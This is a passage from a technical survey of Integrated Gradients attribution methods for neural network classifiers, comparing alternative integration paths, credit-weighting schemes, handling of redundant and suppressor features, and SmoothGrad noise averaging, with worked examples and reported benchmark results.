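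A photograph at 5 per cent of its brightness is unlike most training images, and ordinary training does little to keep gradients small for such images. *Guided Integrated Gradients* reports that gradients along the straight path were about ten times as large as the rate at which the output changed. For one image, the output had almost stopped changing after 30 per cent of the path, but the gradients stayed large to the end. Gradients at different points on the path tended to be correlated, so their components perpendicular to it did not cancel out as they would have if their directions were random, and credit accumulated on pixels unrelated to the object.

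Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2022), in *Distilled Gradient Aggregation*, found a related effect in a small ReLU network with two inputs. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. When they changed only x1, and kept the input in the same region, which did not contain the baseline, the IG scores of both features changed because the line from the baseline to the input now crossed other regions in different proportions. Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in a two-dimensional function around the origin and recorded the scores at the point (1, 1). The bump never came near that point, but the IG scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line between the baseline and the point.

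This is not obviously an error. IG explains the change in the network's output from the baseline to the input, and a bump along the path is part of that change by definition. The scores mislead only people who take them to describe the network's behaviour near the input. Most users of heat maps probably do, which is the best reason to look for another path.

### Paths that add detail gradually

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan proposed Blur IG in 2020. Its path starts from a fully blurred copy of the image and gradually removes the blur. In the notation of Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, with L_α for the image blurred by a Gaussian filter of variance α, the score of pixel i is

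BlurIG_i(x) = ∫ from α=∞ to α=0 of ∂f/∂x_i (L_α) · (dL_α,i/dα) dα

Integrating along a path of decreasing blur replaces the constant factor x_i − x′_i with the rate at which the pixel changes as the blur decreases. The blurred image serves as the baseline, so the user does not have to choose one. The path depends only on the image, so Completeness, Linearity, Sensitivity(b) and Implementation Invariance still hold. Symmetry can fail, because two pixels with the same starting and final values may have different neighbours and so change at different times.

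Yang and colleagues compared Blur IG with IG on eleven ImageNet classifiers, and which method did better depended on the test. When they copied the highest-scoring pixels into a black image, Blur IG did worse on all eleven. When they copied the pixels into a blurred image and compared the classifier's accuracy at equal compressed file size, Blur IG did better on all eleven. When they kept the blurred images but replaced file size with a measure of visual similarity, Blur IG did worse on seven.

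Spectral IG, from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also goes from coarse to fine. It treats each colour channel of the difference x − x′ as a matrix and splits it by singular value decomposition into simple patterns of decreasing strength, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ ... . The strong patterns usually carry large shapes and the weak ones carry texture and noise. The path is

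γ(α) = x′ + Σ_k φ_k(α) · σ_k · u_k · v_kᵀ

where u_k and v_k are the singular vectors and φ_k rises from 0 to 1 during a window that opens earlier for stronger patterns. With the recommended setting, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40 per cent of the path, one half as strong between 30 and 70 per cent, and the weakest over the last 40 per cent. If all the windows cover the whole path, Spectral IG reduces to IG.

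Spectral IG satisfies the same axioms as Blur IG. Kim and colleagues also prove that its attribution map rotates with the image if rotating the image by 90 degrees never changes the classifier's output. This differs from the Symmetry axiom of the 2017 paper, which concerns pairs of features. Along both methods' paths, a pixel may brighten and later darken again. A black pixel can therefore get a nonzero score, which removes the blind spot. However, the theorems about monotone paths no longer apply, so a feature may get a negative score even if increasing any feature never lowers the output.

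Kim and colleagues tested ten methods on three image collections (ImageNet, pet breeds and flowers) with three networks. Their main measure, DiffID, adds the highest-scoring pixels to an empty image, removes them from the full one, and takes the difference between the two output curves. Spectral IG came first in seven of the nine combinations. On ImageNet with ResNet18 it scored 0.342, against 0.312 for Blur IG and 0.159 for IG. On the small images of CIFAR-10, they replaced the half of the pixels that Spectral IG scored highest and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to about 30 per cent, lower than with any rival method. Spectral IG took 16 per cent longer to run than IG. In a pilot study on text, it approached IG's results only when the settings made it nearly identical to IG, presumably because a matrix of word vectors has no coarse shapes. They also acknowledge that the decomposition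 is optimal for reconstructing the picture, but that this does not make the scores faithful.

### Paths that avoid steep gradients or unrealistic images

Guided IG uses the network's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute gradients. This greedily approximates the path with the smallest total of absolute credits. Finding that path exactly would require knowing the network's output everywhere.

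For the function f = x1 + x1·x2, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), IG gives 1.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2. The gradient at the baseline is (1, 0), so Guided IG moves x2 first, and the output stays at 0 because x1 is still 0. It then moves x1, the output rises to 2, and x1 gets all the credit. x2 gets a score of zero even though it doubles the output once x1 is present. A low gradient early on the path may mean that a feature is irrelevant, or only that its effect depends on another feature that hasn't moved yet.

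The user can limit such detours with anchors, points on the straight line that the path must pass through. With one anchor, at (0.5, 0.5), the scores in this example become 1.75 and 0.25. More anchors bring the scores closer to IG's.

Guided IG satisfies Completeness, both Sensitivity axioms and Implementation Invariance, but not Linearity, because adding another function can change the path. The scores are (2, 0) for x1 + x1·x2 and, on any path, (0, 3) for 3·x2, so Linearity would require (2, 3) for their sum. But the gradient of the sum at the baseline is (1, 3), so Guided IG moves x1 first and gives (1, 4).

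In the paper's own tests on ImageNet photographs, with a black baseline, Guided IG raised the AUC from 0.655 to 0.712 for one of three networks, with similar gains for the others. On the retina images it scored only 0.619, far below IG's 0.833, but with 20 anchors it scored 0.863. Another test used random closed paths that start and end at the same image, for which every pixel should ideally score zero. Guided IG's mean squared error was 19 per cent of IG's for MobileNet, 24 per cent for Inception and 28 per cent for ResNet, though any method that produced smaller scores would also reduce this error. Guided IG must compute its steps one after another, so it is slower than IG on hardware that can compute many gradients at once.

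A third approach is to keep the intermediate images realistic. Realistic images form a thin curved region in the space of all possible images, called the data manifold. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) approximates it with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and reconstructs them. The path is the smoothest route through the reconstructions, and the score is the usual integral of ∂f/∂x_i along it. The method keeps Completeness, Sensitivity(a) and Implementation Invariance. The autoencoder's quality limits the quality of the explanations, and in the paper the classifier was trained on reconstructed images so that it would match the path.

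In Kim and colleagues' tests on ordinary classifiers, the manifold method brought no real improvement over IG. On ImageNet it scored 0.160 against IG's 0.159 with ResNet18, 0.235 against 0.240 with VGG16 and 0.194 against 0.192 with InceptionV3, and it was slightly worse on both smaller datasets. These results come from a competing team, but they count against the idea that unrealistic intermediate images are the main source of noise. They therefore give some support to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025), which measures distance by the explained network's derivatives rather than by the data. The paper adds an axiom that rules out cancellation between features, which is debatable because the features in a function such as x1 − x2 do oppose each other.

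### Changing the weights along the path

IDGI, the method of Yang and colleagues, leaves the path alone and changes how each step divides its credit. If the output changes by d during a step and the gradient is g, feature i receives

d · g_i² / Σ_k g_k²

The shares add up to d, so completeness holds exactly even with few steps. In the earlier example, with the gradient (101, −99) and a rise of 0.02, the two pixels receive 0.0102 and 0.0098 instead of 1.01 and −0.99. This removes the large opposing scores, but it also hides the fact that the second pixel was pulling the output down, because every feature's share takes the sign of d.

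IDGI also drops the factor x_i − x′_i. For the bright-and-dark detector with a black baseline, it gives 0.79 to the white pixel and 0.21 to the black one, even though the black pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline. Some users will welcome credit for the black pixel. Squared gradients depend on units. Converting a column of a table from metres to centimetres divides its squared gradient by 10,000, so its score can almost disappear although the model's predictions are the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI violates Linearity, and they guarantee Sensitivity(a) only if the output rises or falls steadily along the path.

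Adding IDGI to IG, Guided IG and Blur IG improved each method on every measure for all eleven classifiers. The tests used 200 steps and 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified images per classifier. On DenseNet169, for example, adding IDGI to IG raised the insertion score (the average class probability as the top pixels are added to a black image) from 0.350 to 0.503.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, replace these shares with softer ones:

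w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_k exp(g_k²/τ)

A small temperature τ concentrates the credit on the steepest features, and a large one spreads it evenly. The method uses τ = 3, chosen after trying values from 0.001 to 1,000. The shares sum to 1, so the method satisfies completeness, but it violates Linearity and Sensitivity(b). It violates Sensitivity(b) because a feature with zero gradient still gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 before normalization. For f = x1 with an irrelevant second input, τ = 3 gives x1 a score of 0.58 and the irrelevant input 0.42.

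This also explains much of the method's reported stability. At τ = 3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.1 gets only 0.3 per cent more credit than a pixel with zero gradient. A map that gave all pixels the same score would be useless, yet it would hardly change under small perturbations. Myana and colleagues perturbed 100 ImageNet images and recorded the largest change in each map. On ResNet101 it was 0.000086 for their method, 0.010 for IDGI and 0.687 for IG. Relative to the size of the map and of the input, the advantage was smaller but still large, at 1.07 against 12.5 for the next best method. They warn that low noise does not guarantee faithfulness, and on tests of faithfulness their average lead over the next best method was 0.44 per cent. Such a small lead is unsurprising, because within any single step their formula ranks the features in the same order as IDGI.

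Myana and colleagues found IDGI worse than plain IG at locating objects on all six ImageNet networks they tested, while Yang and colleagues found it better on all eleven of theirs. Different scoring methods may explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used either a threshold-free measure or the best threshold for each map, while Myana and colleagues scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over fixed thresholds. With this scaling, a few very bright pixels push the rest of the object below the threshold.

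### Path-Sampled IG and the claim about noise

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average IG over baselines picked from the straight line itself. A gradient at position α counts only for the baselines that lie before it, so the average reduces to a single weighted integral:

PSIG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ G(α) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here G(α) is the fraction of baselines that lie before α. With uniform sampling, G(α) = α. Linearity and Implementation Invariance still hold, but Completeness does not hold in its usual form, because the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output along the line.

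Kamalov and colleagues state that uniform sampling reduces the variance of the scores to one third. They treat each gradient as a signal plus independent random noise. Under this assumption, a weight w(α) multiplies the noise variance by ∫w² dα, which is 1/3 for w = α.

Weighting the gradients by α also shrinks the signal. If the true gradient is constant, its score is multiplied by ∫α dα = 1/2, while the standard deviation of the noise is multiplied by √(1/3) ≈ 0.577. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls to 0.5/0.577 ≈ 0.87 of its value for IG. Halving all the IG scores would reduce the variance even further, to one quarter, but would leave this ratio unchanged. For a constant signal, no weighting gives a higher ratio than IG's uniform weighting, since (∫w dα)² is never larger than ∫w² dα.

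The weighting helps if the signal grows towards the input. With a true gradient proportional to α, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 15 per cent higher than IG's. In saturated networks, the weighting lowers the ratio. If all of the signal lies in the first fifth of the path, roughly where the 2016 classifier's curves flattened, the ratio falls to 0.17 times IG's. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the weighted score is 0.25, while IG gives 1.

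The experiments do not test any of this. Kamalov and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three functions of three variables, adding artificial noise to the gradients. The variance ratios were 0.336, 0.334 and 0.339, which confirms the integral. They did not measure the signal or test a neural network. One of the functions was x1 + x2 + x3, which has constant gradients, the case in which the scores halve.

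### Paths through distributions

Murphy and Shrestha average the network's output over many noisy inputs at each point of the path and attribute the changes in that average. For images, their Reveal-IG starts with independent Gaussian noise in every pixel, centred on the average colour. It then moves the centres to the pixel values of the photograph while reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25. Write G for the expected output, μ_i for the centre and ℓ_i for the logarithm of the variance. The score is

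a_i = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂μ_i · dμ_i/dt + ∂G/∂ℓ_i · dℓ_i/dt) dt

The method can assign credit to a pixel both when its value changes and when it becomes more certain. The scores satisfy Completeness only for the expected output, and the path ends at a slightly noisy version of the input. The path does not depend on the network, so Linearity and Implementation Invariance also hold. The early inputs are pure noise and no more realistic than a dim photograph, but averaging over many of them is meant to dilute the odd gradients. For tables, the method reweights values that occur in the training data, so it needs no derivatives of the model.

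Murphy and Shrestha report their largest gains on tests that use the sign of the scores. One test removed random groups of pixels and measured how well the summed scores predicted the change in output. On ResNet-50, Reveal-IG scored 0.080, compared with 0.036 for Guided IG and 0.020 for IG, and results were similar on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The relative gains are large, but 0.080 is still very low if 1 means perfect agreement. Results on tabular data were mixed, and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did better on several measures. Reveal-IG took 1.1 seconds to compute one map on ResNet-50, against 0.165 seconds for IG, and 1.5 seconds on one tabular dataset, against a few milliseconds for IG.

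### Comparing the results of different teams

Several teams have tested both Blur IG and Guided IG while proposing something else. In this table higher is better, but the scales differ from row to row:

| Team | Test and network | IG | Blur IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guided Integrated Gradients* | Overlap with outlined objects, Inception v2 | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.712 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Output kept while low-scoring pixels go first, Inception-V3 | 0.243 | not tested | 0.255 |
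| Yang and colleagues | Insertion into a black image, InceptionV3 | 0.348 | 0.305 | 0.368 |
| Kim and colleagues | Insertion minus deletion, InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.347 | 0.303 |
| Murphy and Shrestha | Insertion minus deletion with blurred filling, ResNet-50 | 0.080 | 0.199 | 0.133 |
| Myana and colleagues | Insertion, ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.310 | 0.381 |

Guided IG usually beats IG, though not on ResNet101. Myana and colleagues also found it worse than IG on all six networks when they deleted the top pixels. Blur IG ranges from clearly worse than IG to more than twice as good. Each team was also promoting its own method, and none of the 2026 methods has independent results here. Without agreement on the tests, these numbers do not justify giving up Linearity or Sensitivity(b) for a cleaner picture. A precaution that gives up neither is to compute ordinary IG with two or three baselines and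 distrust any feature whose score depends heavily on the choice.

### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey argue that a heat map means little without the choices behind it, and IG involves more choices than most captions mention. To reproduce the map, another person needs the exact network, the preprocessing of the input, and the class and output that the map explains, including whether that output is a logit or a probability. They also need the baseline's actual values. "Zero" is black for raw pixels but the average colour once the software has centred them, so Kim and colleagues' description, "black image (zero tensor)", is ambiguous on its own. If the baselines are sampled, the report should give their source, number and random seed.

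Next, the reader needs to know the path and its settings, such as the anchors for Guided IG, the maximum blur for Blur IG, the overlap for Spectral IG or the temperature for the entropy-based method. The number and placement of the steps determine the numerical error, so both should be reported, along with the completeness gap if the method is meant to satisfy completeness. Finally, the reader must know how the three colour channels were combined into one score, whether the map keeps the sign, and how the software scaled or clipped the values for display. An adequate caption might read: "IG for the logit of 'tabby cat'; ResNet-50 with public weights, standard normalisation; baseline black before normalisation; straight path, 200 midpoint steps, gap 1.5 per cent; channels summed, sign kept, top 1 per cent of absolute values clipped."

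## Why attribution maps credit redundant features

Papers on attribution call features redundant in three different situations, and a method that copes with one of them may fail in another.

The function itself may need only one of several features. For example, a spam filter may flag an email that contains any one of three suspicious phrases, so adding a second phrase doesn't change the result. Anyone who can run the model can check this by adding and removing the phrases.

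Features may also be correlated in the data. A table that records height in both inches and centimetres holds the same information twice. If the model uses only the inches, its function contains no redundancy, and IG gives the centimetres a score of zero. If the model converts both columns to one unit and averages them, setting either column to zero halves the result. The function then depends on both columns, even though a model retrained on just one would predict equally well.

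Finally, several small parts of one input may each be enough for the prediction. For example, a classifier may recognise a bird from its head or wing alone. These regions can replace each other, but their individual pixels can't, because no single pixel of the head is enough for the prediction and the classifier may need the whole head if it can't see the wing.

### The four-feature example

A function with four inputs shows what happens to the scores when the function needs only one of several features:

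f(x) = 0.6·[1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2)(1 − x3)] + 0.15·x4

Each input is 0 when the feature is absent and 1 when it is present. The bracket equals 1 when at least one of x1, x2 and x3 is present, so these three features are redundant. Any one of them raises the output by 0.6, and adding the other two then changes nothing. Feature x4 adds 0.15 regardless of the other features. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) and 0.75 at the input (1, 1, 1, 1).

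The partial derivative with respect to x1 is 0.6·(1 − x2)(1 − x3). On the straight line from the baseline, all features equal α, so the derivative is 0.6·(1 − α)². Its average over the line is 0.2, which is the score for x1. Features x2 and x3 get the same score, and x4 gets 0.15. With n copies instead of three, each copy gets 0.6/n.

| Measure | Each copy | x4 |
|---|---|---|
| IG, three copies | 0.20 | 0.15 |
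| IG, five copies | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Gradient at the input | 0 | 0.15 |
| Fall in output when only this feature is removed | 0 | 0.15 |
| Rise in output when only this feature is added to the baseline | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Suppose a user keeps only the two features with the highest IG scores. With three copies, both are copies and together yield an output of 0.6, while x1 and x4 would yield 0.75. With five copies, x4 has the highest score, so a user who keeps only the top feature gets an output of 0.15, although any copy alone would yield 0.6. The scores are correct in both cases and add up to 0.75, but with five copies IG splits the same 0.6 of shared evidence among more features, so each one looks less important. For the same reason, evidence that covers a large area of an image can look faint next to a small, distinctive spot.

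The gradient and single-feature removal do worse here because both give the copies zero. This suggests that only x4 matters, although the copies account for four-fifths of the output. The cause is again saturation, this time across several features. At the input, the other two copies already hold the bracket at 1, so changing x1 has no effect. IG avoids this because it also uses gradients from points where no copy is fully present, and seven-eighths of each copy's score comes from the first half of the line.

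The Shapley value gives the same scores as IG in this example. Whichever copy comes first in an ordering gets the whole 0.6, and each of the three comes first in a third of the orderings. Methods that don't use gradients can therefore split credit among copies too.

### How far an IG score can be from a marginal gain

The marginal gain of a feature is how much a set's score increases when that feature is added. For x1 in the example, the gain is 0.6 if the set is empty and 0 if the set already contains another copy. A single number per feature cannot represent both values, and IG's 0.2 lies between them.

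Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, prove a bound on the difference between the IG score and the marginal gain from the baseline. They write the model's output as a function g of n switches, each of which moves one feature from its baseline value (0) to its input value (1). Their Lemma 4.3 implies that

|IG_i − [g(only i on) − g(all off)]| ≤ ½ · max |Σ_{j≠i} H_ij|

H_ij is the second derivative of g, which measures how the slope in feature i changes as feature j changes, and the maximum runs over all settings of the switches. The proof compares the slope in feature i at two points, one with all switches at t and one with only switch i at t. These slopes differ by at most t times the maximum, and the average of t from 0 to 1 is ½. (The lemma as printed takes the maximum over all features as well, but the proof works for each feature separately.)

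For x4, all second derivatives with other features are zero, so the IG score equals the marginal gain, and both are 0.15. For x1, the sum of second derivatives reaches 1.2 in size at the baseline, so the bound is 0.6, while the actual gap is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With five copies, the bound rises to 1.2 but the gap is only 0.48. A bound of 1.2 is useless for a function whose output never exceeds 0.75, so the lemma shows the source of the gap but may not estimate its size well.

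Axiotis and colleagues describe these second derivatives as correlations between the input variables. The term is misleading, because the second derivatives depend only on the function. If a model averages height in inches and height in centimetres, its second derivatives are all zero, however closely the two columns agree. A large gap between a feature's IG attribution and its gain alone doesn't prove redundancy either. For x1·x2, either feature alone gains nothing, but IG gives each ½ because the output increases only when both are present.

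Axiotis and colleagues consider exact copies of a feature in their Lemma 4.4. If g depends on features 1 to t only through the largest of their switches, IG with a baseline of zero gives all t features the same score. Someone could therefore fill the top of a ranking by duplicating the strongest feature. Axiotis and colleagues point out that fixing one copy at its input value and running IG again prevents this, because the other copies then score zero. Their algorithm, Greedy PIG, repeats this step.

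The lemma has a technical flaw, because IG is undefined for a maximum whose arguments stay equal along the whole line, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out for max(x1, x2). The bracket in the four-feature example avoids this problem. It equals the maximum whenever every switch is fully on or off but is smooth in between, so the equal split follows from symmetry. The second half of the argument still holds with the maximum. Once x1 is fixed at 1, the other copies stay below it until the end of the line, so their slopes are zero.

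### Evidence from trained classifiers

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how much of an image a classifier needs. They searched for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the class probability above a threshold when the average colour replaces all other pixels. The search repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers this probability least. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, three convolutional networks needed on average less than 5 per cent of the pixels to reach 99 per cent confidence. When the search kept 5 per cent of the pixels, a ResNet18 classified 94.8 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for full images. With randomly chosen pixels, its accuracy was 10 per cent, which is chance level.

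Once the chosen 5 per cent are present, the other 95 per cent add almost nothing to accuracy. They can still be useful, though, because a second search method found different sufficient subsets in the same dataset, concentrated near the edges of the pictures. The subsets also depended on the network. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8 per cent of the first one's subsets correctly.

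High confidence on a nearly blank image could be an accident, since such images are unlike the training data and the search selects for confidence. To rule this out, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the 5 per cent subsets, and these reached 92 to 95 per cent accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. The subsets therefore carry information about the class, but some of it may be in the pixels' positions rather than their colours. The search used the first network's prediction to decide which pixels to keep, so a new network could learn to infer that prediction from their positions.

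On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of about 9 per cent of an image's pixels to classify it with 90 per cent confidence. In one picture of a pizza, the pixels sufficient for that confidence were mostly on the plate and table.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of a VGG network's original confidence. For about 80 per cent of the images, ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image, were enough. When they instead ranked the patches with either of two ordinary heat-map methods, ten patches were enough for only about half of the images.

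They report an average of about two non-overlapping sufficient regions per image, but their own breakdown gives an average of about 1.2. With the widest search, 79 per cent of the images had one such region, 15 per cent had two and 3 per cent had three or four. This supports the weaker conclusion that at least 18 per cent of the images had two or more separate regions that each sufficed, or 31 per cent if the regions could share one patch. The true shares may be higher, because a heat map guided the search and may have caused it to miss some regions.

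A list of scores cannot describe such a prediction fully. Suppose one classifier requires (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4), while another requires (x1 or x3) and (x2 or x4). IG gives each feature 0.25 in smooth versions of both classifiers, because the four features play equal roles within each one. The scores therefore don't show that x1 and x4 together satisfy the second rule but not the first.

Shitole and colleagues therefore drew a graph for each image, with up to three sufficient regions at the top and, below them, the network's confidence after single patches were removed. They showed 60 students two partly covered versions of a picture and asked which one the network would classify more confidently. Students with the graph answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average, against 5.3 and 5.4 for the two heat-map methods, where guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations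 of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that people with no explanation scored 57 per cent, so the heat maps did not help. But the comparison favours the graph, because the graph already shows what happens when patches disappear, which is close to what the students were asked.

All of these results come from convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016, so the percentages may not hold for current models. For text, Carter and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Feng and colleagues, which used a similar technique on language-processing models but did not test whether the meaningless patterns it found were genuine regularities of the dataset. They also cite a 2019 paper by Niven and Kao as evidence that major language benchmarks contain spurious statistical shortcuts.

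### Suppressor variables

Correlation in the data can also lead an attribution map to credit a feature that carries no information about the class. Suppose a scan shows disease (s = 1) or health (s = −1), and the scanner makes the whole picture brighter (d = 1) or darker (d = −1), regardless of the patient's condition. A pixel on the relevant tissue records x1 = s + d, and a pixel in an empty corner records x2 = d. The model f = x1 − x2 recovers s perfectly.

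For a diseased patient in a bright scan, the input is (2, 1). IG with a baseline of zero gives the tissue pixel x1 a score of 2 and the corner pixel x2 a score of −1, although half of all bright scans come from healthy patients. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature. It has a nonzero weight only because it is correlated with x1, so if the scanner's brightness did not affect the tissue pixel, the best model would give the corner pixel a weight of zero.

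A suppressor is the opposite of a redundant feature, since it is useless by itself but improves the prediction when combined with other features. Its score of −1 is faithful, because the model does subtract x2. But a doctor who sees a strong negative score in the corner of the map may wrongly conclude that something there is evidence against the disease.

IG can also explain how well a model fits a whole dataset, which changes the suppressor's score. Axiotis and colleagues apply IG to the squared error of a linear regression, where a feature's score is its coefficient times the sum, over all examples, of the feature's value times the target. (Their printed formula counts the coefficient twice; this version satisfies completeness.) Over the four combinations of s and d, x1 scores 4 and x2 scores zero, because x2 is uncorrelated with s. These scores can mislead in the opposite direction, because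 a developer who dropped x2 would lose half of the fit. The model with both pixels has a squared error of 0, while the best linear model without the corner pixel has an error of 2.

### Sharing credit or selecting features

Whether the equal scores for x1, x2 and x3 are a fault depends on what the explanation is for. The Symmetry axiom requires equal scores because the copies play the same role, so crediting x1 but not x2 would be arbitrary.

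Other researchers want an explanation to name as few features as possible. Manupriya, Menta and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Attribution Methods by Learning Submodular Functions*, require a useful feature to score lower when other useful features are present than when they are absent. They object that existing maps spread across the image, which is a drawback when a brain tumour occupies only a small area. Axiotis and colleagues measure how well a method meets a similar aim by dividing the output from its top k features by the best output any k features could yield. In the four-feature example, IG scores 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for k = 2. With five copies, it scores only 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 for k = 1. Axiotis and colleagues acknowledge that this measure does not suit users who want scores for all features, in which case redundant features should get equal credit.

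In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) treat the way IG and Shapley-based methods handle redundancy as a failure of reliability. They argue that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor counts as important. This is reasonable, and IG breaks the rule in the five-copy example, where x4 moves to the top. Their formal test is stricter. It deletes the score of one of two nearly identical features and checks whether the other score matches that of a single merged feature. With two copies in the four-feature function, IG gives each 0.3. If the merged feature carries the whole 0.6, the remaining 0.3 is too low and IG fails. IG would pass if the test added the two scores instead. Sharing credit equally therefore fails this test by construction, even when the total is right.

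An attribution map used for an audit should share credit among redundant features. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer. If the ruler and the lesion would each suffice for the prediction, a method that selects the fewest features may select the lesion and leave out the ruler, which the auditor needs to find. Similarly, a surgeon looking at a scan with three tumours needs to see all of them, even if any one would trigger the classifier.

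Selecting a few features suits a user who has to act on a short list. A hospital deciding which few measurements to collect doesn't need five versions of the same one, and someone checking a prediction in ten seconds needs a small region that is enough to produce it. But selection has to break ties between redundant features, so it shows only that the chosen features are sufficient, and the model may still use the others.

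### Group scores and conditional scores

Scoring copies as a group removes the problem of split credit. Because of completeness, a user can add up IG scores, so x1, x2 and x3 get 0.6 together. This total stays the same however many copies there are, so the group always ranks above x4. The user has to decide which features belong together. Correlation in the data is a common guide, but it can group a column that the model uses with one that it doesn't. Switching features off one by one and then all together shows whether they are substitutes in the function.

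Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose a group score called BlockCIR for whole datasets. For each example, it multiplies a feature's distance from its typical value by the output's distance from its own typical value. The product is positive if both are high or both are low. The score of a group is

½ · (1 + N/D)

where N is the sum of these products over the group and all examples, and D is the sum of their absolute values. Adding exact copies multiplies N and D by the same factor, so the score does not change. But BlockCIR never probes the function. If a model reads the inches and ignores the centimetres, both columns get the same score. The paper compares rankings with those of other methods and leaves out tests that alter the input, so its results do not show whether the scores are faithful.

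A conditional score measures what a feature adds when closely related features are already known. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) takes the information that a feature gives about the model's output beyond what a few strongly related features already give, and divides it by the information that all of them together give about the output. The score lies between 0 and 1, and an exact copy scores 0. In the scanner example, the tissue pixel scores 1. The corner pixel scores 0.5, because the tissue value alone leaves the diagnosis open in half of the cases and the corner then settles it. A conditional score thus gives a suppressor credit for what it adds in combination with other features. Like BlockCIR, MCIR describes a whole dataset and does not use gradients. Its clearest advantage came in experiments with artificially inserted near-duplicates, while the comparisons on real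 data were mixed.

A conditional score is misleading without a group score, because every member of a set of exact copies scores zero even if the set determines the prediction. For a single prediction, a user can get both without a new method by adding up the IG scores of a group and then removing and adding its members one at a time. In the four-feature example, this would show that x1, x2 and x3 together contribute 0.6, that any one of them is enough to produce that contribution, and that removing any single one does not change the prediction.

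## Averaging over noise, over methods and over trained models

An attribution map can change when someone adds invisible noise to the image, switches to another attribution method or retrains the network. A common response is to average many maps, which cancels random differences between them. This helps if the differences are errors and all the maps estimate the same quantity.

### Why gradients differ between nearly identical images

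In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image in small steps towards a slightly noisy copy of itself. All the images along the way looked the same to a person, and the network classified every one correctly. But the derivatives for the three colour channels of a single pixel rose and fell sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

Ordinary training pushes a network's outputs towards the right values and puts no direct constraint on its slopes. Small ripples in the output can therefore carry large gradients. For example, the function

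f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet its slope swings between −9 and 11. Networks with ReLUs have a similar problem, because the gradient jumps at every border between their linear regions.

Kamalov and colleagues call such gradients "shattered" and treat the fluctuations as noise, but the network is deterministic, so the fluctuations are a real property of its function. Smilkov and colleagues concede that a speckled map may be faithful, because the network may depend on scattered pixels. Axiotis and colleagues agree that a grainy map isn't necessarily bad, since a network's predictions need not follow human ideas about the picture.

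### SmoothGrad explains a blurred function

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the input:

SG_i(x) = (1/N) · Σ_{k=1..N} ∂f/∂x_i (x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independent for every feature. To see what the average converges to, define the blurred function f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], the mean output over all noisy copies of x. The distribution of the noise doesn't depend on x, so one can swap the order of averaging and differentiating:

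E[∂f/∂x_i (x + ε)] = ∂/∂x_i E[f(x + ε)] = ∂f_σ/∂x_i (x)

So with unlimited samples, SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of f_σ. The swap is valid for ReLU networks too, because their slopes are bounded and the noise almost never lands exactly on a kink. In the rippled example, noise with σ = 0.003 shrinks the ripples enough to keep the slope between 0.89 and 1.11.

SmoothGrad's average describes the overall trend of f well, but not its behaviour at a single point. If a tiny change to an image can flip its classification, the averaging may hide this weakness, which a developer worried about attacks would want to see.

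Saturation also remains a problem, because SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, only over a wider neighbourhood than the gradient does. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 1 below x = 1 and slope 0 above it. At x = 2, SmoothGrad's score is therefore the probability that the noise is less than −1, which is 2 per cent for σ = 0.5 and 16 per cent for σ = 1. IG averages the slope over the line from 0 to 2, which gives 0.5.

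### How much noise and how many samples

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. They chose these values by eye, using the Inception v3 classifier, and found that the best level varied between images. Too little noise leaves the speckles, and too much obscures the object's structure.

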